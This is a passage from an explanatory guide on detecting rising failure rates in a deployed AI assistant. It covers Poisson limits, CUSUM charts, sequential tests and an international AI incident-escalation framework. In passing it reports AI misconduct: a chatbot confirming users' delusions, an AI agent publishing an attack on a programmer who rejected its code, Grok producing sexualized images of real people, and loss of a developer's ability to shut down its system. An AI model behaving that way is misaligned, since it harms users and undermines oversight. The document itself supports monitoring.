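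They also suggest that improvements elsewhere could have contributed, because users of a better model have fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about. Suppose refund errors make up 8 of the marketplace's 100 weekly complaints. If engineers fix the problems behind half of the other 92, refund errors become 8 of 54 complaints. Their share rises from 8% to 15%, even though the assistant makes no more of them than before.

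### What developers find in their own logs

A developer can search conversations directly instead of waiting for complaints, and it knows how many conversations there were. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates of how common some rare problems are, based on such searches. Their headline figures look similar but measure different things.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that this would be about 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. The figure describes users' apparent condition, not whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms or responded badly, so it is not a count of incidents. The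 rate also depends on the unit, since the same signs appeared in only 0.01% of messages. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change.

OpenAI also measured ChatGPT's own failures. On a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader scored the updated model as meeting the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. For difficult mental health conversations in real use, it reported only that responses falling short of its standards became 65% less common after the update. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many such responses remained. A 65% reduction could take failures from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%.

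Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. They found severe potential for "reality distortion", such as Claude confirming a user's delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. This figure takes into account both what Claude did and what the user said, but it measures potential harm, not proven harm.

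The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never come back to mention it. On a large service, even a rate this low could affect many people, which may be a reason to escalate even if the rate isn't rising.

A developer's estimate can also rise because users bring different topics to the model. In the Anthropic study, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development. Suppose the rate is 8% for relationship advice and 1% for everything else. If relationship advice grows from 5% to 10% of conversations, the overall rate rises from 1.35% to 1.7% even though the model hasn't changed. Developers can account for this by comparing rates within each topic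 over time, but they may not have the old data. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations to study trends because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

### Why a slightly inaccurate classifier can swamp a rare failure

Suppose the marketplace builds a classifier to find refund errors in its million weekly conversations, 80 of which contain one. The classifier detects 90% of the errors and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations. It is right about 99.9% of the time, but its weekly output looks like this:

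| | Contains an error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | about 1,000 | about 1,072 |
| Not flagged | 8 | about 998,920 | about 998,928 |

Only about 7% of the flagged conversations contain an error. False alarms dominate because there are so many more conversations in which the assistant made no refund error. In general:

share of flags that are correct = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

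where p is the true failure rate, d is the share of failures that the classifier detects and f is the share of other conversations that it flags by mistake. OpenAI makes the same point about medical tests. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The false alarms can hide a real increase in errors. If the bad update doubles the errors to 160, the classifier catches 144 of them and total flags rise from 1,072 to 1,144, or about 7%. False alarms can also make errors appear to increase when they haven't. If customers start phrasing their questions differently and the classifier wrongly flags 0.12% of conversations instead of 0.1%, total flags rise by 19%. A manager looking only at total flags would worry more about the second change than the first.

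A company can correct for known error rates:

estimated failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

With the correct values, this formula recovers the 80 errors. But if the company thinks f is 0.09% when it is 0.1%, the formula gives 191. When a failure is rare, even a small error in f can badly distort the estimated failure rate.

The published estimates could have the same problem. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false positives but does not say how many. If the 0.07% is the share of users that the system flags, and it wrongly flags 0.03% of unaffected users, more than 40% of those flagged would be false alarms. In the Anthropic study, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, and a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would still count as within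 one level. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

The simplest remedy is for people to check every conversation the classifier flags. At two minutes each, 1,072 conversations would take about 36 hours a week, and the doubling from 72 to 144 confirmed errors would then be obvious. Checking a random sample of the flags would take less time but give a rougher estimate.

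Errors that the classifier misses are harder to find because there are only 8 among almost a million unflagged conversations. A random check of 10,000 would probably find none. The marketplace can instead give the classifier test conversations with known refund errors and see how many it catches. It should repeat the test whenever the classifier or the assistant changes, since a classifier trained on earlier wrong answers may not recognize new ones.

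## Statistical tests for a rising failure rate

Suppose the marketplace has sorted its reports and has a weekly count of refund errors that it trusts. The count averages 8, but chance alone could make it 5 one week and 12 the next. The marketplace has to decide how high a count should trigger an investigation.

Most tests for a rising failure rate come from factories, where engineers watch for rising defects, and from public health agencies, which watch for outbreaks. They compare new counts with a baseline, the failure rate expected if nothing has changed. A difference too large to put down to chance is a signal, meaning that a person should investigate. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) similarly treats signals in reports of drug side effects as a way to decide which reports to read more closely, not as proof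 that a drug did harm.

### How much a steady count varies

If errors occur independently and at a constant average rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly x errors in a week is

P(x) = e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

where λ is the mean, here 8. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √8, or about 2.8. About 79% of weeks will have between 5 and 11 errors.

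A common rule is to signal when a count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives this limit as λ + 3√λ. For the marketplace, the limit is 16.5, so a week with 17 or more errors produces a signal. If the error rate hasn't changed, the chance of a signal in any one week is about 0.0037. Ontario Tech University's *Statistical quality control tipsheet* gives the average wait for a signal as 1 divided by the weekly probability, so a false alarm occurs about once every 270 weeks.

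The rule is slow to detect moderate rises. If an update pushes the mean to 12, the chance of 17 or more errors in a given week is about 0.10. Detection takes about ten weeks on average, by which time 40 extra customers have lost money. The rise has a 12% chance of going unnoticed for more than 20 weeks.

Three standard deviations is only a convention, and the marketplace can choose another limit:

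| Signal at | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 12 | Average time to detect a rise to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 errors | 29 weeks | 3 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 17 errors | 270 weeks | 10 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 20 errors | 3,950 weeks | 47 weeks | 5.3 weeks |

If each alarm leads to a two-hour review, a limit of 14 means the company spends about four hours a year on false alarms. That seems worthwhile to find a 50% rise in three weeks instead of ten, at least while the company is monitoring only this failure.

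### Adding up small excesses

The three-sigma rule ignores history. Five weeks in a row with 13 errors would be very unusual for a mean of 8, but none of them reaches 17. A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the excess instead:

S = max(0, previous S + count − k)

The total S starts at zero and cannot go below it. It grows when the count exceeds a reference value k and shrinks when the count is lower. A signal occurs when S passes a limit, usually written h.

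To choose k, the marketplace first decides what size of rise it wants to catch. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula. For a rise from 8 to 12 it is

k = (12 − 8) / ln(12/8) ≈ 9.9

A count above 9.9 is more likely if the mean is 12 than if it is 8, and a count below 9.9 is more likely if the mean is 8. Each week therefore moves S toward or away from the conclusion that the rate has risen. Here is what happens over five weeks with a limit of 10:

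| Week | Count | Count − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 13 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 14 | 4.1 | 10.4 |

S passed 10 in week 5, though no week came near 17 errors. S was last at zero in week 1, so engineers might first check what changed around week 2.

The limit controls how often false alarms occur. Heidema and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms and then find the smallest limit that achieves it, by simulation or exact calculation. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* applied a CUSUM to weekly reports from veterinarians, with k and h chosen to give one false alarm every 52 weeks.

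With the marketplace's limit of 10, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 330 weeks and detects a rise to 12 in about five and a half weeks on average. That is nearly twice as fast as the three-sigma rule, with slightly fewer false alarms. Raising the limit to 12 would more than double the time between false alarms and add about a week to detection. The CUSUM has little advantage for a sudden doubling, which the three-sigma rule catches in just over two weeks, so it makes sense to run both.

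### Choosing a baseline

These calculations assume that the marketplace knows its normal mean is exactly 8. In practice it has to estimate the mean from past weeks, and a slightly low estimate can cause many more false alarms. Suppose it averages 12 normal weeks and gets 7. If the true mean is 8, an average of 7 or lower would happen by chance about one time in eight. The three-sigma limit would drop to 15 errors, and false alarms would come every 58 weeks instead of every 270.

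Heidema and colleagues found that when they calculated a CUSUM's limit as if the estimated baseline were exact, there was a 40% to 60% chance that false alarms would come more often than intended. When events were rare, averaging 0.1 per period, the time between false alarms still varied widely from one estimated baseline to another, even after 1,000 periods of data.

They raised the limit enough to allow for the uncertainty, which slowed detection, then recovered some of the lost speed by adding expert knowledge about plausible baselines. On past reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among returning travelers, this version detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

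The marketplace also has to decide when to update its baseline. If it always uses the average of the last 12 weeks, a slow rise will pull the baseline up too. An error rate that grows by 2% a week doubles in 35 weeks but is never more than about 13% above its own 12-week average.

GHTF's *Global Guidance for Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* (2006), written by an international group working to align device regulation, sensibly recommends lowering the baseline when a product improves. If the failure rate rises, the manufacturer should find the cause and bring the rate back to its old level or lower. The marketplace could follow this rule by freezing the baseline and requiring a manager to approve any increase in it.

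### Adjusting for exposure

When the marketplace expands to two million conversations a week, it should expect 16 errors a week even if the assistant is as accurate as before. An unadjusted limit of 17 would then produce a signal in more than two weeks out of five. The remedy is to set the limit for the failure rate instead of the count. Iowa State University's formula for this is

limit = λ + 3√(λ/n)

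where λ is now the normal rate per million conversations and n is the number of conversations in millions.

| Conversations in the week | Expected errors | Signal at |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 4 | 11 errors (22 per million) |
| 1 million | 8 | 17 errors (17 per million) |
| 2 million | 16 | 29 errors (14.5 per million) |

Busy weeks give more precise estimates of the failure rate, so a smaller proportional rise is enough to trigger a signal. In a week with half the usual traffic, the rate has to be almost three times normal to trigger one.

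A CUSUM can use a different k each week. To look for a 50% rise in a week with two million conversations, the marketplace would double k to about 19.7. Rogerson and Yamada, in *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, did something similar for lung infections among patients of Boston-area clinics. They calculated an expected number of visits for each day from the month, the long-term trend and whether it was a weekend. They warn that if these estimates are inaccurate, the alarms will reflect the model's errors more than changes in public health.

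Exposure also has to measure opportunities for the failure. Wheeler, in *What About Charts for Count Data?*, calls this the "area of opportunity" and says that a count is not well defined without it. For refund errors, the best measure is probably the number of conversations about refunds. After the holidays, those might triple while total conversations rise by only 20%. If the assistant made errors in the same share of refund conversations as before, refund errors would also triple, and dividing them by all conversations would make the failure rate look two and a half times as high.

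### Comparing two periods

Sometimes the history is too short to provide a baseline. Suppose the marketplace has only one week of data from before an update and one from after, with equal traffic, and it had 8 errors in the first week and 17 in the second.

If the update changed nothing, each of the 25 errors was equally likely to fall in either week, like 25 tosses of a fair coin. The probability that 17 or more fall in the second week is about 0.054. The usual standard requires a probability below 0.05, so the rise is not statistically significant, even though the errors more than doubled.

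The three-sigma rule would have signaled at 17 because it treats the mean of 8 as known, whereas this test estimates it from only one week of data. The true mean could be 11 or 12, with the first week's count low by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 13% fall to a more than fivefold rise, so reporting this result as "no increase" would be a serious mistake.

Comparing two single weeks would also miss a real doubling of the mean, from 8 to 16, more often than not. Comparing ten weeks on each side would be far more informative. With 80 errors before and 170 after, the proportional rise is the same, but the probability of seeing a rise that large if the underlying rate had not changed is below one in ten million.

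An error's chance of falling in a given week equals that week's share of the traffic if the failure rate is constant. If the second week had twice as many conversations as the first, each error had a two-thirds chance of falling in it. About 17 of the 25 errors would then be expected in the second week, so there is no sign that the failure rate rose.

### When errors come in clusters

Errors are often not independent. One outdated policy page can cause a dozen wrong answers in an afternoon, and a customer who gets a wrong answer may ask again and get another. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitors should treat a language model's interactions as connected, because its users, tools and information sources all respond to earlier interactions. When errors cluster like this, their counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts,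 which statisticians call overdispersion.

Suppose the marketplace averages 8 errors a week but the variance is 16, twice what a Poisson distribution predicts. Under the negative binomial distribution, a standard model for such counts, the chance of 17 or more errors in a normal week is 0.032. False alarms would then occur every 31 weeks on average, instead of every 270.

To check for this, the marketplace can divide the variance of its past weekly counts by their mean. A ratio well above 1 indicates overdispersion. SigmaZone's software does a similar check and offers the Laney U′ chart, which adjusts the limits. With a variance of 16, the standard deviation is 4, so the three-sigma limit rises to 20 and it takes 21 errors in a week to trigger a signal. False alarms then occur about once every 160 weeks.

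Wider limits also make real rises harder to detect, so it is worth looking for the cause of the extra variation before widening the limits. If most of it comes from customers who ask twice, merging their reports may solve the problem.

### Watching many failures at once

False alarms add up when a service tracks many kinds of failure. If the marketplace applies the three-sigma rule to 200 categories, each with a mean of 8 failures a week, it should expect 200 × 0.0037, or about 0.7 false alarms a week. That is nearly 40 a year, enough for its staff to start ignoring the alarms.

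The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep false alarms to one in 270 weeks across all 200 categories, the marketplace would have to raise each category's limit from 17 to 23. A doubling in any one category would then take about 17 weeks to detect, instead of two. A rise to 12 a week would take more than six years.

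Rogerson and Yamada needed an even stricter correction because they watched 287 small areas for 303 days. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, they set each area's CUSUM to give one false alarm in about 1.7 million days, or more than 4,600 years. Even so, 58 areas signaled. Visits had risen by about 10% across the region, and many CUSUMs detected the increase as the excess accumulated.

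Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of signals that are false. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* describes using it with CUSUMs to detect a salmonella outbreak. This approach suits a company whose reviewers can accept that, say, one signal in five will be false. If they investigated ten signals in a bad month, they could expect about eight to be real.

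Watching fewer categories also helps. The European Medicines Agency recommends concentrating on the events that matter most medically and testing any detection system on the database where it will be used. The marketplace could replay two years of its own reports and see how soon each rule would have caught updates it now knows were bad. It could then set a low limit for a few failures that are expensive or dangerous and a high one for the rest.

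### Looking at the data every week

The two-period test is designed to be run once. If a manager runs it every week on new data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Running each weekly test on all the data collected so far reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One type works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The marketplace starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the mean has risen from 8 to 12. After a week with x errors, it multiplies its money by

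(12/8)^x × e^(−(12 − 8))

This is how many times more likely the count is with a mean of 12 than with a mean of 8. If the mean is still 8, the bet is fair, so the money doesn't grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the betting continues. The marketplace can therefore check as often as it likes and raise an alarm when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

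With the same five weekly counts, 8, 11, 13, 12 and 14, the money at the end of each week is $0.47, $0.74, $2.65, $6.30 and $33.70. The test signals in week five. The CUSUM signaled in the same week because both methods add up the same evidence.

The betting test and the CUSUM differ if the rise comes late. After a year of normal weeks, the bettor will have lost almost everything and will need most of another year at the higher rate to win it back. A CUSUM never falls below zero, so a long normal period doesn't delay it in detecting a new rise, but it will eventually give a false alarm. The CUSUM is usually better for a product that changes constantly. The betting test is better for checking a single update, provided the marketplace starts a new bet at its release.

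### Monitoring models with few human labels

Recent research applies sequential tests directly to deployed AI models. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the common case where people can check only a few of a model's answers. A second model, such as a language model judge, checks many more. The method uses the human-checked answers to estimate the second model's error and correct for it.

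Suppose the judge finds errors in 3% of 10,000 refund conversations. People check another 500 and find errors in 2%, while the judge finds errors in 2.5% of the same 500. The judge overcounts by half a percentage point, so the simplest correction lowers the 3% estimate to 2.5%. The method raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the current error rate exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original rate plus a tolerance set in advance. It limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, without assuming anything about the judge's accuracy.

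The marketplace couldn't adopt the method as is, for two reasons. First, customers report about 8 refund errors per million conversations. Even if the true number is ten times that, a random sample of 500 conversations would almost certainly contain none, leaving little to correct the judge with. Second, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If the rate doubled after a normal year, the average would take another year to rise by half. Restarting the monitor with each update would help.

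*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends sequential monitoring to models that continue to learn after release, comparing the losses of successive versions with those of the original. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting tests to find settings that have become unsafe. The marketplace might use such a test to monitor the confidence level below which the assistant hands a customer to an employee. If errors rose too far at the current level, the test would mark it as unreliable and the company could choose a higher one.

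Whichever test it uses, the company should decide beforehand what it will do after a signal. Xie's suggestions include an audit, human review, switching to a fallback system and suspending the feature.

### Finding a group that is harmed more often

An overall count can stay level while the assistant gets worse for some groups of customers. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential method for finding such groups from reports alone. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all users, and flags the group if the first is more than a chosen multiple of the second.

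Suppose that 10% of the marketplace's conversations are with customers writing in Spanish, and the chosen multiple is 1.5. The test bets that more than 15% of error reports come from these customers. With a stake of $1 for every dollar held, each report from a Spanish-speaking customer multiplies the money by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. Dai and colleagues instead adjust the stake as reports arrive. If the marketplace tests five language groups and accepts a 5% chance of ever wrongly flagging one, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for signaling from $20 to $100. If Spanish speakers actually send 25% of the reports, the test would take around 140 reports to reach $100, or about four months at eight reports a week.

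Dai and colleagues tested the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With a multiple of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Correcting for testing 29 groups delayed detection only slightly. The conditions favored the method, since the researchers already knew which side effect to examine.

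A group may also send more reports because its members are more willing to complain. To allow for this, Dai and colleagues divide the multiple by the largest plausible difference in willingness to report. If Spanish speakers are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average customer to report an error, a signal that they send at least 1.5 times the average rate of reports means that their true error rate is at least 1.2 times the average.

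The researchers used records of 183,000 rejected mortgage applications, with simulated complaints, to look for groups whose financially healthy applicants were rejected unusually often. When healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints to flag a group at a multiple of 1.2, and 4,157 at a multiple of 1.6. When healthy applicants were the least likely to complain, the test needed fewer complaints, but the groups it flagged first tended to be less badly affected. One faster test, at a multiple of 1.6, flagged groups whose rejection rate was on average only 5% above normal.

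For escalation, the method works best alongside a test of the overall rate. If an update doubled errors for every customer, each group's share of the reports would stay the same, and the method would not detect the increase.

### When failures become more severe

A failure can get worse without becoming more frequent, and a count of incidents would not show the change. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft guide to EU device rules, gives the example of an eye device that causes mild irritation at first and scratches on the cornea later.

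The marketplace could sort its errors by how much the customer lost, and compare two periods of about 12 weeks each:

| Loss per error | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 90 | 75 |
| $50 to $500 | 8 | 17 |
| Over $500 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The total hasn't changed, but errors costing $50 or more have risen from 10 to 25. If the two periods were alike, the probability of a shift at least this large toward the later one would be about 0.005. As with its grouping keys, the company should choose the $50 threshold before it sees the data.

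Tracking the average severity level can be misleading because the levels are only ranks. A Level 4 harm isn't twice as bad as a Level 2 harm. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, lists using ordinary statistical methods on ranked data as a common mistake among manufacturers.

The share of failures that are severe also rises when engineers fix many of the minor ones, which is an improvement. The marketplace should therefore also check whether severe failures have become more frequent per conversation.

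The most severe outcomes may not have happened yet. Suppose the assistant has told 20 customers that they can keep using a recalled phone charger, and none of them was hurt. If each case had a probability p of causing an injury, the chance of seeing no injuries in 20 cases would be (1 − p)^20, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%. The record is therefore too short to establish that the advice is fairly safe, since it is consistent with an injury in about one case out of seven.

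Under the statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of injury is about 3/n after n events with no injury. For 20 events that gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 events without an injury, and no company should wait for 300 people to use a dangerous charger. The 14% is only an upper limit, and engineers who know why the charger was recalled can probably estimate the probability better. Without such knowledge, 20 events without an injury are a poor reason to keep a low rating.

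### Significant and important rises

Whether a rise is statistically significant depends heavily on how much data there is. The marketplace, with 8 errors a week, needs more than twice its usual count to pass the three-sigma limit. A service with 80,000 errors a week would pass it with a rise of just over 1%. A manager who escalated rises based on significance alone would spend a lot of time on tiny changes in large services and miss it when errors nearly doubled in a small one.

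EU device law requires manufacturers to report a rise in non-serious incidents only if the rise is statistically significant and could change the balance between the device's risks and benefits. The Johner Institute suggests treating a change as significant when it moves the probability or severity of harm into a higher class on the manufacturer's own scale. This shortcut is easy to apply, but wide classes would hide large rises, just as wide severity levels do.

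A tolerance like the one Zhang and colleagues use is more precise. The marketplace might accept up to 12 errors per million conversations and test whether the rate is above 12 instead of 8. A trivial rise in a large service would then no longer produce a signal, but the test could still take months to detect a rise that mattered in a small one. The marketplace should therefore also have a rule for acting before the evidence is conclusive. GHTF recommends reporting a sudden large increase before the trend is confirmed, and acting immediately, regardless of the number of events, when the possible harm is severe enough. Under the second recommendation, the marketplace would have escalated the advice about the charger the first time.

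## Grounds for reclassification other than a rising rate

The charger advice needed a higher rating before there was anything to count. Other failures can deserve a higher rating for reasons that counting them would not show, such as when the harm is permanent or when a fix that should have ended the failure did not work.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, put several such grounds in order and ran real incidents through them. They began with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and older fields such as finance and public health, and reduced them to eight criteria:

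1. **Was AI a causal factor?** If it clearly wasn't, discard the incident. If the evidence is weak, keep the incident and investigate.
2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exclude military systems, for example.
3. **Has one of three emergencies occurred?** These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model; and a developer's loss of confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. Any of them means escalating at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
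4. **Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one?** If so, assess them together. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for similar behavior in different models.
5. **Has harm in any one category reached Level 4 or 5 on MIT's scale?** If so, escalate.
6. **Does harm that crosses borders call for international action?** If so, escalate, or send an alert in some milder cases.
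7. **Is some of the harm irreversible, with consequences in other countries?** If so, escalate.
8. **Was there a near miss that would have reached Level 4 or 5, and could the same thing happen in other systems?** If so, send an alert.

Reviewers discard whatever is left. The framework is meant to decide when governments need to work together, a much narrower question than when a company should escalate. A year of the marketplace's reported refund errors would reach only Level 2 at the fifth step. At the sixth, however, the detailed instructions call for escalating any confirmed harm in two or more countries, however minor. Taken literally, they would require an international response to a $40 error in each of the marketplace's two countries. The researchers almost certainly did not intend this, and a company that borrowed the framework would have to add a minimum severity.

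### Ten incidents

The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents:

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Users of X made sexualized images of real people with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 countries |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Serious near miss |
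| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe at a larger scale |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
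| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert police to a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm as a group |
| A Russian-linked network published disinformation for AI models to absorb | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm |

"Discard" means only that the incident needs no international response under this framework. The researchers put the military case at Level 5, higher than any other case in the set, and suggest referring such cases to another body. Their reason for discarding it is puzzling, because their second criterion excludes no field.

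The researchers chose the ten incidents and made the judgments themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Most of the documented cases of psychological harm were in the United States, so the researchers inferred from the worldwide use of chatbots that the harm had crossed borders. None of the ten incidents was as mundane as a refund error, so the test provides almost no evidence about how often applying the criteria would lead to a trivial incident being escalated. The test is more useful for finding where the criteria fail.

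### Three million images

The Grok case shows how events that are each rated as modest can add up. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). According to TechSpot, the count covered 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, which makes about 160,000 images in a day. Gomez and colleagues call 6,700 the peak, but it is the hourly average for that day, so the number in the busiest hour was probably higher.

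The Decoder reported an estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images, about 23,000 of them likely to show children. The estimate came from an AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. The OECD's incident monitor covers the whole episode in a single entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might be a Level 2 or 3 harm, while the images together reach Level 4 or 5. A reviewer who looked at one image at a time would therefore keep monitoring and never escalate. But elsewhere in the paper, they rate the total at only Level 3 and escalate the case because it crossed borders. Both ratings are possible because MIT's scale doesn't specify how many humiliating images make a Level 4 harm. Refund errors are easier to add up because they are all measured in dollars.

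The images also caused Level 3 harm in several categories at once. But the fifth criterion requires at least one category to reach Level 4 by itself, so even an incident at Level 3 in all ten categories would not meet it.

Adding the categories together would count some harms more than once. A single undressed image, for example, can count as toxic content, an invasion of privacy and a violation of rights, so it would be counted three times. The nuclear industry's seven-level scale, INES, also avoids adding. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User’s Manual* (2009), an event is assessed in up to three areas and takes the highest of the ratings.

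Rating an incident by its highest category alone gives too low a rating when the categories describe separate harms to different people, as when one incident injures some customers and bankrupts others. A sensible compromise is to add up harm within each category and, when several categories reach Level 3, have a senior reviewer check whether those categories describe the same harm.

### Why escalation triggers miss incidents

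Gomez and colleagues found that triggers depend on definitions and data that often don't exist yet. A trigger such as "Escalate if psychological harm is severe" is useless without a definition of severe psychological harm and data that would reveal it. They identify three designs that lead reviewers to miss incidents, and a shorter workshop version of the paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth.

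Some rules require confirmed harm before an incident can be escalated, but a developer that notices someone has stolen its model's weights may never find out what the thief does with them. By the time anyone confirms harm, it may be too late to prevent more. Under other rules, reviewers assess incidents only one at a time, so they could miss the Grok case.

A third group of rules uses legal terms that nobody can test quickly. The EU's AI Act includes infringements of legal obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". Before an engineer could check for one, lawyers would have to list the obligations and work out what breaking each would look like in the company's data. The researchers recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident. The fourth problem is treating a continuing harm as a single event.

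Better triggers would not solve the data problem. The Russian influence campaign appears in the AI Incident Database as four incidents, three of which left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected them, sometimes years later. By then the framework's time windows had closed, and the framework has no procedure for reopening them. The marketplace could avoid this by letting reviewers reopen an old group of errors whenever new evidence links it to a recent one.

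### What could have happened

The harm a failure causes depends partly on luck. Researchers from the security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes. It contained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software act on behalf of an account. Moltbook secured the database within hours, and Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm at Level 2 or 3. They estimate that the harm could have reached Level 4 or 5 if criminals had exploited the weakness first. The argument for rating a failure by its worst credible outcome is that the weakness would have been the same in either case.

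People can imagine a disaster following from almost any failure. A customer who loses $40 might miss a rent payment and be evicted, but nobody should rate refund errors as evictions. INES has a useful procedure for this, in which the rater first rates the worse event as if it had happened, then lowers the rating according to how unlikely it was.

In one of the manual's examples, a reactor leaked 22 tonnes of coolant during refueling. If the leak had grown into a small loss-of-coolant accident, it would have been a Level 1 event, because all the safety systems were available. The operators were unlikely to let it grow, so the rating drops to Level 0. By the same reasoning, the charger advice should be rated close to its potential severity, because a customer only has to follow it to be in danger.

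A new permission, such as letting the marketplace's assistant issue refunds, can change the worst credible outcome before anything goes wrong. When Gomez and colleagues varied the Moltbook case by adding users and widening permissions, the result changed from an alert to escalation.

They nevertheless rejected a system's autonomy as a separate criterion, because their loss-of-control trigger covers the cases they care about. That trigger is too narrow for a company, because the marketplace could shut its assistant down at any time and still lose a lot of money before it did.

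However, products gain permissions all the time, and reviewers can't re-rate every known failure whenever one does. The marketplace could re-rate failures only when a new permission lets the assistant spend money or delete records, and then only the unresolved failures in the part of the system that receives the permission.

### Permanent harm and vulnerable people

Money can usually be repaid, but a private image that has spread online can't be recalled. To judge how much of a harm is permanent, Gomez and colleagues ask whether people can stop it, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the wider damage. They also give a formula for what remains:

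lasting harm = (C × N × D) + R

Here C is the cost per victim, N is the number of victims, D is the share of the harm that nobody can undo, and R is the cost of reaching a new normal. Suppose an old policy page causes 80 errors of $40 each. At first the marketplace doesn't know whether it can find the customers, so it should assume that D is 1 and that the full $3,200 is permanently lost. If it later identifies three-quarters of them from its logs, D falls to 0.25 and the lasting loss falls to $800, plus the cost of the clean-up.

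The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that keeping one's options open has value when the consequences of a decision are uncertain and possibly permanent. Starting with the worst case follows this argument. If the marketplace gives the errors a low severity rating on the first day and lets the logs expire, it can't find the affected customers later.

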